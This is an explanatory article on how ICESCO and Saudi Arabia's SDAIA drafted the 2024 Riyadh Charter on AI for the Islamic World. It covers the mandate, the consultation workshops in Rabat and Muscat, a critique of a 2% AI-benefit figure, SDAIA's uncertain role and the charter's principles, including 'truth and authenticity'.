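# How ICESCO and Saudi Arabia's SDAIA drafted the 2024 Riyadh Charter on AI

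## What are ICESCO and SDAIA, and why did ICESCO want its own AI charter?

The Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World is a set of ethical principles and recommendations on the design, use and governance of AI. The Islamic World Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (ICESCO), an intergovernmental body based in Rabat, Morocco, launched it in Riyadh on 11 September 2024. Its partner in the launch was the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA), the Saudi government body responsible for data and AI.

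The charter's full title varies across official pages. ICESCO's launch notice, *At the Global AI Summit* (2024), uses "Riyadh AI Ethics Charter for the Islamic World", while ICESCO (2025), announcing a later agreement with SDAIA, used "Riyadh Charter on AI Ethics in the Islamic World". The charter is separate from two documents with similar names. One is the Riyadh AI Call for Action Declaration, which the Digital Cooperation Organization (2022) announced on behalf of its eleven member states. The other is the Riyadh Declaration of December 2024, covered in the Saudi communications ministry's notice *Saudi Arabia Announces Riyadh Declaration for Inclusive, Innovative and Impactful AI* (MCIT, 2024).

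Governments that endorse a non-binding ethics charter like this one agree on what good conduct looks like, but they take on no legal duty to enforce it, and nobody can fine a company for breaching it. Its influence depends on what people do with it afterwards, for example when a ministry copies a principle into a procurement rule. The fullest account of what ICESCO wanted is its paper *Islamic World Artificial Intelligence Charter* (2024), prepared for education ministers who met in Muscat that October. ICESCO described an ethical charter meant to teach and raise awareness, and denied any attempt to limit academic, industrial or commercial freedom.

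### The two bodies

ICESCO dates from a founding conference in Fez in 1982. It is an offshoot of the Organization of Islamic Cooperation (OIC), the main intergovernmental grouping of Muslim-majority countries, and any full OIC member may join. Recent documents count 53 member states. The figure in ICESCO's *IWAIC Regional Workshop Asia & Middle East Regions* (2024), the concept note for a July 2024 workshop on the draft, is 54. (IWAIC is short for Islamic World AI Charter, ICESCO's working title before the launch.)

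ICESCO's constitution, which it also calls a Charter, appears in *Charter and Statutes of the Islamic World Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022). The constitution already includes artificial intelligence among the fields in which members aim to coordinate. A secretariat called the General Directorate, led by Director General Salim M. AlMalik, handles day-to-day work. It sits below the General Conference and the Executive Council, and every member state has a seat in both.

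The General Conference is ICESCO's highest organ. Governments send ministers or the heads of their national commissions for education, science and culture. It meets in regular session every four years. It met in Cairo in 2021, so the next regular session was due in 2025, though the Executive Council and others can ask for an extraordinary one. The Executive Council meets at least once a year. Each state has one representative on it, with expertise in ICESCO's fields, and decisions require two thirds of those attending.

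Under ICESCO's constitution, the General Directorate drafts agreements and recommendations, the Executive Council examines each draft and forwards it with a report, and the General Conference adopts it. A state that approves the text must then submit it to its own competent authorities within a year so that they can decide what to do about it. The constitution requires the state to consider the text but not to obey it, and this requirement applies once the General Conference has adopted the text. So if the Riyadh Charter counts as a recommendation in this sense, it matters a good deal whether the Executive Council or the General Conference has voted on it.

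SDAIA, by contrast, is a Saudi government authority, which King Salman created by royal order on 30 August 2019. According to the translation in Amlak's *Royal Decrees*, the order ties the authority directly to the Prime Minister and gives it a board under the Deputy Prime Minister. The first board included the ministers of finance, commerce and communications, but also the interior minister, the national security adviser and the heads of General Intelligence and State Security. Al Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA Spearheads Saudi Arabia's AI Transformation and Ethical Innovation* names Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who is also Prime Minister, as chairman. Abdullah bin Sharaf Alghamdi was the authority's president in September 2026, according to Hassan's (2026) *‘Turn shared principles into action,’ Saudi AI chief tells UNESCO forum*.

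Saudipedia's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA)* (2025) describes SDAIA as the sole body responsible for national data and lists cloud services and the national data and AI strategies among its tasks. SDAIA also developed the kingdom's Personal Data Protection Law and the regulations under it, according to Al Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA Builds Regulatory Environment for Data, AI to Promote Responsible Use*. ICESCO, by contrast, cannot compel any of the more than fifty governments it can address to regulate AI.

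### The order to write a charter

The idea of a charter seems to have come from ICESCO's own staff. At the Executive Council's 43rd session, in Rabat on 23–24 December 2022, a representative of the General Directorate presented an "Outline of the Draft Charter of Artificial Intelligence and Metaverse". The metaverse was the fashionable name for shared virtual worlds that people enter through headsets or screens.

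ICESCO printed the resulting decision in its Muscat paper. The Council adopted the outline, subject to its members' observations. It tasked ICESCO with preparing a "Charter of Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World" that also covered the metaverse and related technologies. ICESCO then had to submit the text to both the Council and the General Conference, which would decide whether to adopt it. Member states were to support the charter once both bodies had adopted it. The charter was to provide a procedural framework for using AI in ICESCO's fields, one that fitted the "specificities, values and orientations" of the Islamic world. ICESCO's concept note describes the mandate as unanimous. The printed decision mentions deliberations and observations but records no vote.

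The metaverse faded from the project over the next two years. In the July 2024 concept note, ICESCO still called the draft the "Artificial Intelligence and Metaverse Charter" in one place. The October paper repeated that sentence without the words "and Metaverse". The description of the charter's scope still included virtual reality.

The Executive Council discussed the charter again in 2024, at its 44th session in Jeddah. According to ICESCO, which summarizes the decision but does not give its text, the Council approved a progress report, commended the early work and called on ICESCO to continue. It also stressed that the charter should align with other relevant international and regional documents, to get the most benefit from AI and keep the risk of misuse low. Both governing bodies still had to adopt the charter. The Council approved the finished version in 2025, as Arab News' *Islamic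 nations back Riyadh Charter for AI* (2025) reported.

### ICESCO's argument

Many AI ethics texts already existed when ICESCO began drafting, and it reviewed a number of them. Its international list starts with the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, a short statement from a conference of researchers, and the Montreal Declaration of 2018. The 2019 texts are the European Commission expert group's guidelines for trustworthy AI, *Ethically Aligned Design* from the engineers' association IEEE, and the AI Recommendation of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. The list also includes the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, adopted on 23 November 2021. The latest text is the Jeddah Declaration of 2024, on AI governance and human rights, by the OIC's own Independent Permanent Human Rights Commission.

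ICESCO also read texts from seven of its member states: Malaysia, Oman, Saudi Arabia, Jordan, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar and Egypt. Some are ethics declarations, such as SDAIA's principles of August 2022, and others are national strategies. ICESCO gave priority to the declarations because it saw the strategies as mainly plans for industry and the economy. It singled out Malaysia, Saudi Arabia, Jordan and the UAE for praise because they had built their principles into a governance framework that allows the principles to be applied, and it wanted its own charter to do the same.

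ICESCO considered whether another text was needed when so many already existed, and decided it was because it saw three weaknesses in the existing ones. International organisations present their principles as universal but take no account of differences between societies and cultures. They write for every sector at once, so the principles stay general and abstract. They also fail to distinguish AI that public institutions deploy from AI in commercial and private use.

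ICESCO answers the charge of false universality with what it calls a "local universal". The drafters would start from the cultural, social and moral setting of the Islamic world and look for principles that people elsewhere could also accept. In ICESCO's view, defining an "Islamic path" would give Muslim countries something to contribute to a conversation with others. This different starting point could still lead to much the same principles as everyone else's.

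To avoid being too general, ICESCO proposed limiting the charter to its own fields of education, science and technology, the human and social sciences, and culture. It argued that these fields all deal with knowledge, so the charter could focus on the single question of when it is ethical to use AI and virtual reality to produce, transmit and share knowledge. That question would cover an AI tutor, a machine-written research paper or a chatbot that answers questions about history, but not, for example, credit scoring or weapons.

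ICESCO promised guidelines for public and private uses of AI that vary with the setting and the type of user. The guidance for a ministry that assigns pupils to schools by algorithm would presumably differ from the guidance for a company that sells a homework app.

ICESCO gives a more practical argument later in the same paper, among the findings of its preliminary research. It wrote that the laws of some member states do not protect people adequately against fast-changing AI, and that people in the Islamic world should have the same protection as people elsewhere. ICESCO also wanted more consistency among its members and a stronger position for them in international debates on AI ethics.

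### What could it add to UNESCO's Recommendation?

This argument fits UNESCO poorly. UNESCO's Recommendation was thirteen months old when ICESCO's Executive Council ordered a charter, and most of ICESCO's member states also belong to UNESCO. ICESCO contrasted its own restraint with organisations that "go beyond their areas of expertise", but education, science and culture are UNESCO's areas as well as ICESCO's. ICESCO also placed its draft within a framework of "continuity and integration" with other reference documents and gave UNESCO's Recommendation as an example. Its own review found that international and regional texts already share core principles, including safety, privacy, transparency, human rights and responsibility.

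So a new charter was unlikely to add many new principles, although ICESCO hoped for some, but it could offer different grounds for the old ones. Someone indifferent to a United Nations text may take seriously one based on Islamic teaching, and AlMalik took the charter to such an audience. ICESCO (2025) reports that in May 2025 he presented it in Doha to the council of the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, an OIC body concerned with Islamic jurisprudence, as a "moral compass" anchored in the values of the Islamic world. Reaching such an audience seems to be the best reason for a separate text, but it does less to address the complaint about local context. ICESCO's membership runs from Indonesia to Morocco and beyond, and the concept note describes a "diverse tapestry of cultures". A charter for all of them also has to set aside local differences, though fewer than a global one does.

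A charter of its own could also be more specific than UNESCO's, but ICESCO's papers are inconsistent on this point. In the concept note, ICESCO promises to stick to its own fields, but a few pages later it extends the charter's "applied dimensions" to the environment, sustainable development, work and training, and demography. That is close to the breadth it objected to in others. ICESCO is also inconsistent about the distinction between public and private uses. In the October paper, it includes the distinction in a list of what sets its initiative apart. A second, reworded list on the next page keeps the Islamic grounding and the focus on knowledge but omits the distinction.

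The remaining reason for a separate charter is help with putting principles into practice. ICESCO had found only seven member states with texts worth listing, and in the concept note it mentioned Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan as still working on theirs. For a government with no framework of its own, guidance and training from a regional body could be more useful than another statement of values. UNESCO can also offer such help, and ICESCO did not explain why its members would need a second charter to get it, rather than a programme for carrying out the Recommendation they already had. The two organisations are not rivals in practice, at least for SDAIA, which hosted UNESCO's forum on AI ethics in Riyadh in September 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Delegations Arrive in Riyadh for UNESCO Global Forum on AI Ethics* (2026).

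### The 2% figure

ICESCO gave its case some urgency by opening the concept note with the claim that the Islamic world can expect "only" 2% of the total global benefits of AI in 2030. It cites the consultancy PwC (2018) in a footnote.

The page in the footnote, PwC's *US$320 billion by 2030*, is about the Middle East, but its estimate covers only the six states of the Gulf Cooperation Council (Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman and Qatar) and Egypt. PwC expected AI to add US$320 billion to these seven economies in 2030, about 2% of a possible $15.7 trillion worldwide. Saudi Arabia accounts for $135.2 billion of the US$320 billion. The estimate excludes Indonesia, Pakistan, Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Jordan, which ICESCO discusses as member states in the same concept note.

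The 2% figure therefore covers only seven countries, but ICESCO applied it to more than fifty. PwC's page has no estimate for the Islamic world as a whole. If AI brings any net gain to the other members, the combined share for all members on PwC's model must be above 2%. The difference could be large, because the other members include economies the size of Indonesia's.

The word "only" is also ICESCO's. PwC presented the sum as good news. Its press release of 11 February 2018 put the sum at 11% of the region's GDP, with almost 14% for the UAE and 12.4% for Saudi Arabia, and compared the two countries with southern Europe and developed Asia (PwC, 2018). The region's small share of the world total mostly reflects the small size of its seven economies. The estimate was also conditional. PwC modelled gains from automation and better products while holding everything else constant, and warned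 that actual growth might differ.

By October 2024, the 2% figure had two meanings. In the preface to the Muscat paper, AlMalik says the Islamic world receives 2% of AI's benefits. A few pages later, ICESCO gives 2% as the Islamic world's contribution to the global AI market. These are different quantities, because a country can gain a great deal from AI without selling any. ICESCO concedes in the second passage that the projection is several years old and predates much of the region's progress, but it does not say that the projection covered the Middle East rather than the Islamic world. PwC's *Stephen Anderson highlights the region's rapid AI adoption with CNN* (2024), published that same month, still applied the $320 billion and the 2% to the Middle East.

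## Who was consulted on the draft, and how?

ICESCO held consultation workshops on the charter in Rabat in September 2023, Muscat in July 2024 and Rabat again in August 2024. Most of the participants it has named were government officials or academics. A preliminary study came before the workshops, and SDAIA helped finish the text after them.

### The preliminary study

After the Executive Council ordered a charter in December 2022, ICESCO hired an outside expert to carry out an exploratory study with its own staff. ICESCO's concept note for the Muscat workshop, *IWAIC Regional Workshop Asia & Middle East Regions* (2024), briefly describes the study but does not name the expert. The study covered the benefits and risks of AI, its likely direction in the Islamic world, and the ethical principles in existing international and national texts. In its October 2024 paper for education ministers,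 ICESCO says this research phase ended in a report called *Towards the Elaboration of the Islamic World Artificial Intelligence Charter*, which is presumably the same study. ICESCO does not seem to have published the report.

ICESCO's listed findings are brief, and several restate its reasons for wanting a charter. Others are more directly relevant to the drafting. ICESCO found that member states have adopted AI to different extents, which it links to their different levels of development and growth. It also concluded that the ethics of AI in scientific research needed special attention.

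The study listed equality among the core principles that existing texts share, but listed others, such as solidarity, justice, fairness and non-discrimination, as appearing only in certain texts. This is odd, since it's hard to promise equality without non-discrimination. Perhaps the study compared the texts' wording more than what that wording requires.

In one finding, ICESCO wrote that the public sector, companies, civil society and researchers all had to help set limits on AI.

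### The first workshops, in September 2023

ICESCO held two workshops on 14 and 15 September 2023. The second, at its Rabat headquarters, included university students, technology experts and representatives of civil society organisations (ICESCO, 2023). Marc-Antoine Dilhac, a philosopher at the Université de Montréal, defined AI for them, went through its social and ethical problems and presented the ethical principles he thought most important. The participants then split into four groups to write about how AI could serve education, science, culture and the human sciences. Dilhac and Kais Hammami, the head of ICESCO's foresight centre, supervised the groups, and everyone discussed the results in a final session.

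A year later, in the October 2024 paper, ICESCO described the participants at the two workshops as "leading experts" in AI, foresight and policy, and called the meetings a critical point in defining the charter's principles. It did not mention the students. This account and the earlier one could both be right if the experts came mainly on 14 September.

The workshops also trained ICESCO's project team in foresight and scenario planning so that it could run the later consultations. In the concept note, ICESCO calls the Rabat meeting a "calibration session", which seems the better description.

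Strategic foresight is a planning method in which a group considers several possible futures and asks what each would require. ICESCO's version used scenarios, short descriptions of how AI might affect, for example, a school, a laboratory or a museum. Participants look for what could go well or badly in each scenario and work back to a rule that would help. Rules drafted this way may still make sense when the technology has changed. But whoever writes the scenarios decides which problems people will think about, and ICESCO does not appear to have published its scenarios.

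### Marc-Antoine Dilhac and the Montreal Declaration

Dilhac had worked on a similar project before, the Montreal Declaration, a set of principles for responsible AI that came out of a public consultation in Quebec and was one of the texts ICESCO reviewed. Dilhac started the project in 2017 and chaired its scientific committee, according to the OECD's short biography, *Marc-Antoine Dilhac*. Université de Montréal's *About the Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI* lists Dilhac as scientific co-director, alongside the design professor Christophe Abrassart, and as leader of the committee that developed the text. The university presented the finished declaration in December 2018, according to *Official launch of the Montréal Declaration for Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) from Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. Dilhac is the first author of the project's final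 report.

The exercise in Rabat, with small groups and a final discussion, looks much like the one in Montreal, though ICESCO credits its own foresight centre with the method it used for the charter. The Montreal organisers wrote scenarios set in 2025 and gave them to groups of five to eight people with a facilitator. In one scenario, an AI called AlterEgo helps a primary school teacher by detecting children with learning disabilities. The group asked who could see the data and whether the resulting profile would stay with a child for the rest of their schooling. It proposed, among other things, digital literacy training for teachers, pupils and parents.

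ICESCO does not say that Dilhac was the expert behind the preliminary study, and nothing else links him to it. His documented role was still large for an outsider. ICESCO had complained that existing charters overlook local context, but it then asked Dilhac, a leading author of one of them, to explain the ethics to its participants. That would be fine if the participants supplied the local content and Dilhac only the technique, but in 2023 he also presented principles before the groups had started work.

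### The ICESCO Chair in Oman

Two weeks after the first workshops, ICESCO sent a delegation to Muscat to arrange a Chair for AI Ethics, a programme of research and training at the University of Technology and Applied Sciences. ICESCO (2023) reports that the delegates also met the AI team at Oman's communications ministry. AlMalik and the university's president signed the agreement on 17 January 2024, during the Executive Council's session in Jeddah. According to ICESCO (2024), the chair was to develop research programmes, identify the risks of unethical AI and look for good ways to govern it. The chair's director, Musab Alrawi, is a computer engineer who works on image processing and robotics.

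ICESCO made the charter a core programme of the new chair. AlMalik said the Muscat workshop was the chair's first activity, according to *UTAS organises workshop on charter of AI in Islamic World Charter* (2024), a state news agency report in Times of Oman. The Omani hosts seem to have seen the charter as partly theirs. On the workshop's web page, ICESCO quotes the university's head, Saeed Al-Rubaie, calling the charter one of the chair's key outputs. It also reports that Ali Al Shidhani, an undersecretary at the communications ministry, said the ministry would oversee the charter. Ten weeks later, ICESCO launched it in Saudi Arabia as the Riyadh Charter.

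The UNESCO chair on AI at Sultan Qaboos University remained active after the charter was drafted. ICESCO (2025) describes a workshop on AI ethics in education and health that it ran in partnership with the chair at the end of November 2025.

### Two days in Muscat

The best documented part of the consultation is the workshop for Asia and the Middle East, held on 2–3 July 2024. ICESCO printed a programme for it under the same title as the concept note, *IWAIC Regional Workshop Asia & Middle East Regions* (2024). The first day was mainly five regional panels, with one speaker from each of nineteen states. The table sorts the states by the kind of post their speaker held.

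| Panel | Government officials | University academics | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf | Oman, Saudi Arabia, UAE | Kuwait | Bahrain |
| Other Arab states | Jordan, Lebanon, Palestine, Iraq | | Egypt |
| Central Asia | Azerbaijan, Uzbekistan | | |
| South Asia | Afghanistan | Iran, Pakistan, Bangladesh | |
| Southeast Asia | Maldives | Malaysia, Brunei | |

Eleven of the panel speakers were officials and six were academics. The other two were Jassim Haji of Bahrain, president of an association called the International Group of Artificial Intelligence, and Mohamed Farahat of Egypt, a legal consultant on the United Nations' AI advisory body. Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Qatar, which were all still working on their own ethics frameworks, had no speakers on the panels.

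The panels left little time for ethics, with the five Gulf speakers sharing forty-five minutes. Going by Oman Observer's *AI is a blessing that can bring great benefits*, the country speakers mostly described what their governments were doing with AI. The Emirati official talked about training young people for future jobs, the Palestinian official about a plan to graduate 300 AI specialists, and the Iraqi official about new university colleges. These talks were useful background because they showed how far apart the members were, but they gave the drafters little guidance on what the charter should contain.

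A sixth panel, on responsible and ethical AI, closed the day's discussions. The speakers were Dilhac, the philosopher Emmanuel Goffi and Abrar Abdulnabi of Saal.ai, a company in the UAE. (The programme has Dilhac's posts next to Goffi's name here, evidently by mistake. In its illustrated list of speakers, ICESCO calls Goffi a "Philosopher and Applied Ethics Expert".)

Nobody on the programme had a listed post in Islamic law or theology, which is strange for a charter whose main claim to be different was its grounding in Islamic values. Officials and engineers from Muslim countries can speak about those values, and scholars of religion may have been in the audience. But AlMalik's presentation to the International Islamic Fiqh Academy came eight months after the launch.

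The drafting took place on the second day. Hammami explained the method, and the participants split into four groups. Each group discussed several scenarios and derived ethical principles from them, according to ICESCO's *Regional Workshop on Islamic World AI Charter Concludes Proceedings in Oman* (2024). The groups also proposed ways to oversee AI and make sure people applied the principles. Seven facilitators helped them: four members of ICESCO's staff, an official from the Omani ministry, Alrawi and Dilhac.

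The programme allowed two and a half hours for the proposals on ethics and governance. The participants then had an hour and a half to draft a preamble and a "Working Charter" with a framework, guidelines and operational strategies. That was too little time to write a finished charter, and it's unclear how much text they produced. Al-Rubaie had said the workshop aimed to produce a preliminary draft. Afterwards ICESCO reported principles and proposals from the groups but did not say that they had completed a draft. The next day a government centre in Azerbaijan, whose AI project lead had attended, told the news agency Trend that ICESCO "plans to draft" a charter.

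The participants' demands, as ICESCO summarised them, were moderate and unlikely to draw objections from any government. They wanted legal and ethical frameworks for AI and training in how to use it. They also wanted the charter to agree with international texts while respecting the values of the Islamic world, and to protect individual rights without holding back research.

Haji said in an interview for Oman Observer's *United front* (2024) that countries varied too much in their readiness for AI for a single approach to suit them all, and that AI's economic appeal could overshadow ethical concerns. He suggested a common ethical foundation that each country could adapt. He also thought the Gulf states, with their greater expertise, could lead in building skills elsewhere.

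### Twenty-three countries or forty-three?

Accounts differ on how many countries were represented at the Muscat workshop. ICESCO's *Regional Workshop on Islamic World AI Charter Kicks Off in Muscat* (2024) gives the number as 23, as did Al-Rubaie. But Yousuf wrote of experts from 43 member states in *AI to create 97M new jobs worldwide*, in the print edition of the Oman Daily Observer.

The lower number is much more likely, because the programme had nineteen country speakers and a few more countries could have had people in the audience. Forty-three countries would be about four fifths of ICESCO's membership, and the workshop was for only part of it. The newspaper story also mentions the Executive Council's 43rd session, so the reporter may have mixed up the two numbers. An earlier online version, Oman Observer's *AI to create 97 million jobs worldwide*, has no attendance figure.

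ICESCO also changed its own wording, from 23 "countries" in July to 23 "ICESCO member states" in October. AlMalik had said at the opening that experts came from ICESCO countries "and beyond", and Dilhac worked in Canada, which is not a member. If the July count included non-member countries, fewer than 23 member states took part.

### Africa and Latin America

The second regional workshop took place on 29–30 August 2024 at the Rabat campus of Mohammed VI Polytechnic University, and ICESCO has published less about it. ICESCO (2024) says that officials, experts and representatives of member states attended, but does not say how many or list the countries. Besides ICESCO staff, it names two speakers, Abdulrahman Habib of SDAIA and Anouar Sabri, who led a working group on AI in Morocco's House of Representatives and described the country's experience of governing AI. ICESCO names no participant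 from sub-Saharan Africa or Latin America.

The participants studied cases and national strategies, and again brainstormed about principles and governance. ICESCO says in the October paper that the participants recommended more training, ethical governance of AI, and regional platforms for sharing knowledge. The Muscat participants had asked for similar things. Either the two regions largely agreed or ICESCO's summaries understated their differences.

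The workshop ended twelve days before the launch, which left very little time to change the charter in response to its recommendations. By then ICESCO was talking about "refining" the text, so it presumably already had a draft. African governments probably had less chance to shape the charter than those invited to Muscat, who met ten weeks before the launch.

### How open was the process?

In the October paper, ICESCO calls the charter "participatory by design" and says that academics, policymakers, business leaders, civil society organisations and the general public contributed to it. The evidence is good for academics and policymakers. ICESCO brought together officials and academics from states with very different resources and politics. Participants came from the UAE prime minister's office and the communications ministry of Taliban-ruled Afghanistan, and Saudi Arabia and Iran were on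 the same programme. ICESCO did much more than have a small secretariat write the charter alone and send it to the Council.

The Muscat programme lists Abdulnabi of Saal.ai from business, and the university said other companies would send people. Civil society groups and students took part in September 2023, but it is less certain that they also came to Muscat. Times of Oman reported on the opening day that members of civil society and doctoral students were there, but the passage follows ICESCO's list of intended invitees almost item by item, so it may describe the planned attendance. After the workshop, ICESCO described the participants as "a select group of officials, experts, and representatives" of its member states.

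The claim about the general public has the least support. The students in Rabat come closest, but ICESCO had invited them. In its fullest account of the process, ICESCO mentions no open call for contributions, published draft, written comments or objections. Searches in English, French and Arabic found no draft or comments either. It is less certain that there was no open call, because one could have gone out through universities or national commissions and left little trace online. ICESCO promised five products from the Muscat workshop, including a glossary, a network of experts and a regional committee, but none was a report of what the participants had said.

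Haji told the Oman Observer that ICESCO was "ensuring everyone is involved", by which he meant member states. In that sense the description is fair, at least for the Asian and Middle Eastern members. An intergovernmental body answers to governments and normally consults them first.

Dilhac's earlier project in Montreal was more public. The organisers began with a preliminary declaration built on seven values. Over three months they held fifteen workshops in public places with more than 500 citizens, experts and others, and the final version had ten principles, according to the Université de Montréal. Their task was easier because they worked mostly in one Canadian province and needed no government's approval. But anyone can compare their first and final texts to see what changed after the consultation. Only the final text of the Riyadh Charter is available, so outsiders cannot tell which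 of its principles came from the groups in Muscat and Rabat.

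## What did SDAIA contribute, and what did the text say?

SDAIA hosted the meeting where ICESCO presented the charter project in May 2024, and it sent a senior official to the last workshop that August. ICESCO also credits SDAIA with helping to finish the text, but neither body seems to have explained what SDAIA did. Its role matters because ICESCO has published two different lists of the charter's principles, one from a few weeks after the launch and one from a 2025 agreement with SDAIA. The second list is almost the same as Saudi Arabia's national AI ethics principles.

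### SDAIA's part before the launch

ICESCO had worked with the Saudi government on AI before. In December 2021 it signed a memorandum on smart technologies, AI and big data with the communications ministry, not SDAIA (ICESCO, 2021). Searches found no agreement between ICESCO and SDAIA from before the charter's launch. The earliest one found is dated 15 December 2025, fifteen months after the launch. The two may have exchanged letters or signed something without announcing it, but there seems to be no public document from the drafting period on who would do what.

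SDAIA's involvement is first visible at the Global Artificial Intelligence (GAIN) Assembly, a small meeting in Riyadh held before the much larger GAIN Summit in September. SDAIA organised it with ICESCO and the United Nations' advisory body on AI. The Assembly almost certainly opened on Wednesday 15 May. ICESCO (2024) gives the date as "Wednesday, May 14" in its report of the opening, but that Wednesday was the 15th, and ICESCO's October 2024 paper for education ministers also puts the Assembly on the 15th. The heads of ICESCO and SDAIA, AlMalik and Alghamdi, met on the sidelines at SDAIA's headquarters on 15 May (ICESCO 2024).

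AlMalik announced at the Assembly that ICESCO would launch the "initial results" of the charter at SDAIA's September summit. ICESCO had not yet held either of its regional workshops, in Muscat and Rabat, so it had to fit them in before the summit. By September, ICESCO had a complete charter with Riyadh in its title, and it does not explain why the plan grew.

In May the charter was still ICESCO's project. ICESCO described it as "being prepared by ICESCO", and its staff gave the presentations. Hammami explained the foresight method, and Mohamed Hedi Shili, head of legal affairs, outlined ethical principles for AI. Alghamdi described partnership with ICESCO as a way to exchange views on international governance. On this account, SDAIA was a host and an interested partner, and nothing suggests that it was already drafting the charter.

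In its concept note for the Muscat workshop, ICESCO gave SDAIA a more specific task. Its list of five planned products included a glossary of AI terms "in Partnership with SDAIA", adapted to the languages and cultures of the region. The list named no other outside partner. ICESCO presented the glossary as a reference work and did not connect it with the drafting, though defining a word like "fairness" gives some influence over what a principle of fairness requires.

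A Saudi official spoke on the Gulf panel in Muscat, though ICESCO's later account of that workshop does not mention SDAIA. Abdulrahman Habib, SDAIA's deputy chief strategy officer, spoke at the opening in Rabat. He also directed the International Center for AI Research and Ethics in Riyadh, which UNESCO recognises as an affiliated centre. ICESCO reports that Habib talked about governance models that suit both Islamic values and global standards. His two posts would have made him a natural person to consult on the final text, but ICESCO does not name him or anyone else as having worked on it.

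In the English version of the October paper, ICESCO's statement about finishing the charter is a sentence fragment that refers to SDAIA's "invaluable contribution" to ensuring "the process of the finalization of the charter". The Arabic version, ICESCO's *ميثاق الذكاء الاصطناعي للعالم الإسلامي* (2024), has a complete sentence that credits the launch to SDAIA's valuable contribution to completing the charter. Either wording could equally describe rewriting the principles, doing a legal review, translating the text, giving money or providing a venue. The twelve days between the Rabat workshop and the launch were hardly long enough to redesign a text, so if SDAIA made large changes, it probably started earlier.

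SDAIA's share of the credit has grown since then. The launch press release, carried by The Manila Times (2024), says that ICESCO and SDAIA launched the charter jointly. The Saudi newspaper Okaz counts it among the international achievements of the kingdom's own work on AI ethics. *The Journal of Social Encounters* reprinted the text as *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World* (2026), with ICESCO and SDAIA as joint authors. This is weak evidence of who drafted the charter, since organisations that sponsor a document often sign it together, whoever wrote it.

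### The structure of the charter

ICESCO summarised the charter for the education ministers three weeks after the launch. According to that summary, the charter has a preface, a preamble, principles and recommendations. The summary is a paraphrase of about two pages, and the full text may well contain more.

The preface describes the growing gap between countries in AI and the urgent need to address it by 2030. The preamble bases the charter on Islamic values and treats AI as a tool for the common good, with benefits for education, health care and the preservation of culture. ICESCO had proposed limiting the charter to fields that did not include health care.

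The principles apply to AI systems, people and institutions, and ICESCO warns readers not to confuse the three. The distinction is sensible because they can do different things. A program that marks essays can treat two dialects alike, but a teacher is needed to judge when to rely on the marks, and a school or company is needed to compensate a pupil for a wrong result. ICESCO sorts the principles into four groups.

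The overarching principles are relevance, resilience and precautionary prudence. They cover whether an AI project meets a need in society, whether it can adapt when conditions change, and whether those responsible are cautious enough to avoid unintended harm. Elsewhere in the paper, ICESCO mentions "ethical preconditions" for AI projects, presumably meaning these principles. The principles seem to concern all three kinds of entity.

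The principles for ethical design are human dignity, fairness, well-being and solidarity, and they apply mainly to AI systems. For example, ICESCO says a system should promote inclusion so that marginalised groups also benefit from AI.

The charter has principles of ethical conduct for people: wisdom, responsibility, competence and reliability. ICESCO calls these virtues that developers and users should possess. The Arabic summary's word for wisdom, *hasafa*, is closer to "sound judgement". This approach is less common than setting requirements for systems. It is also harder to check, because an auditor who can test a model for discrimination would struggle to test whether its developer is wise.

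The principles for ethical governance are human control over AI, accountability for its effects, and redress and compensation for people it harms. These are mainly the responsibility of institutions. In its summary, ICESCO does not assign every principle to an entity, and it notes that some apply to more than one. Human control, for example, also depends on how engineers build the system.

The recommendations are practical and fairly modest. ICESCO lists AI training and digital literacy programmes, a coordinated network of research centres, a toolbox for strategic foresight, an annual conference of ministries, and a consortium of public, private and non-governmental organisations. None of them would create the redress and compensation that the governance principles call for. Someone harmed by an AI system needs a complaints office, a court or an insurer, and ministries could at most discuss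 setting one up at the annual conference.

ICESCO had also promised guidelines that distinguish between public and private uses of AI, but its summary does not mention any. The division between systems, people and institutions helps put the principles into practice because it shows who should act, but the summary describes no procedure for acting, such as a risk assessment or a checklist.

### How Islamic is the text?

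In ICESCO's summary, the charter's Islamic content appears more in its purposes than in its list of principles. ICESCO describes AI as a continuation of Islam's scientific traditions and wants AI to uphold the "central role of the family". It reports that the charter encourages teaching material on Islamic history, the work of Muslim scientists and classical Arabic literature. The same part of the paper covers lessons that adapt to each pupil, technical training for teachers and the empowerment of women and girls.

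Dignity, fairness and solidarity could also appear in a secular charter, which is consistent with ICESCO's aim of a "local universal". Its concept note had named the sanctity of life, justice and compassion as central Islamic teachings to extend to AI, and these correspond loosely to dignity, fairness and solidarity. But the summary does not explain how the teachings led to these values, and it cites no scripture or doctrine of Islamic law.

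### Truth and authenticity

ICESCO presents one principle, "truth and authenticity", as new and meant to go beyond transparency and explainability. Transparency usually means telling people that a system is in use and how it works, and explainability means being able to give reasons for a particular output. ICESCO also asks that AI contribute meaningfully to human knowledge and preserve "the integrity of intellectual pursuits". ICESCO (2024) reports that at the launch AlMalik described AI as a challenge to human creativity and original research, then spoke of "truth and originality".

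Suppose a student writes a history thesis on trade across the Sahara with the help of a chatbot. The student discloses this thoroughly, naming the chatbot in the introduction, printing the prompts in an appendix and explaining what it did at each stage. But the chatbot invented one of the sources, a merchant's letter that the thesis treats as real. The chatbot also produced the main argument, which the student only reworded.

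The thesis fails on truth because of the letter, no matter how openly the student disclosed using AI. It fails on authenticity because it shows what the chatbot produced instead of what the student can work out. Other principles also apply. The student lacked the competence or care to check a source. If the chatbot invents letters more often for African than European history, its maker has a design problem. The university needs a human examiner to make the decision and an appeals process for students whom a detection program wrongly flags.

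A harder case is a student who takes a thesis argument from the chatbot, says so, and then spends a year in the archives confirming it. Everything in the thesis is true, but whether it satisfies the second half of the principle may depend on how the Arabic word *asala* is translated. The word can mean either authenticity or originality. ICESCO has used both in English, and its summary doesn't make clear which one the principle requires. Crediting the chatbot might be enough for authenticity, but the thesis may still fall short on originality because its central idea came from elsewhere.

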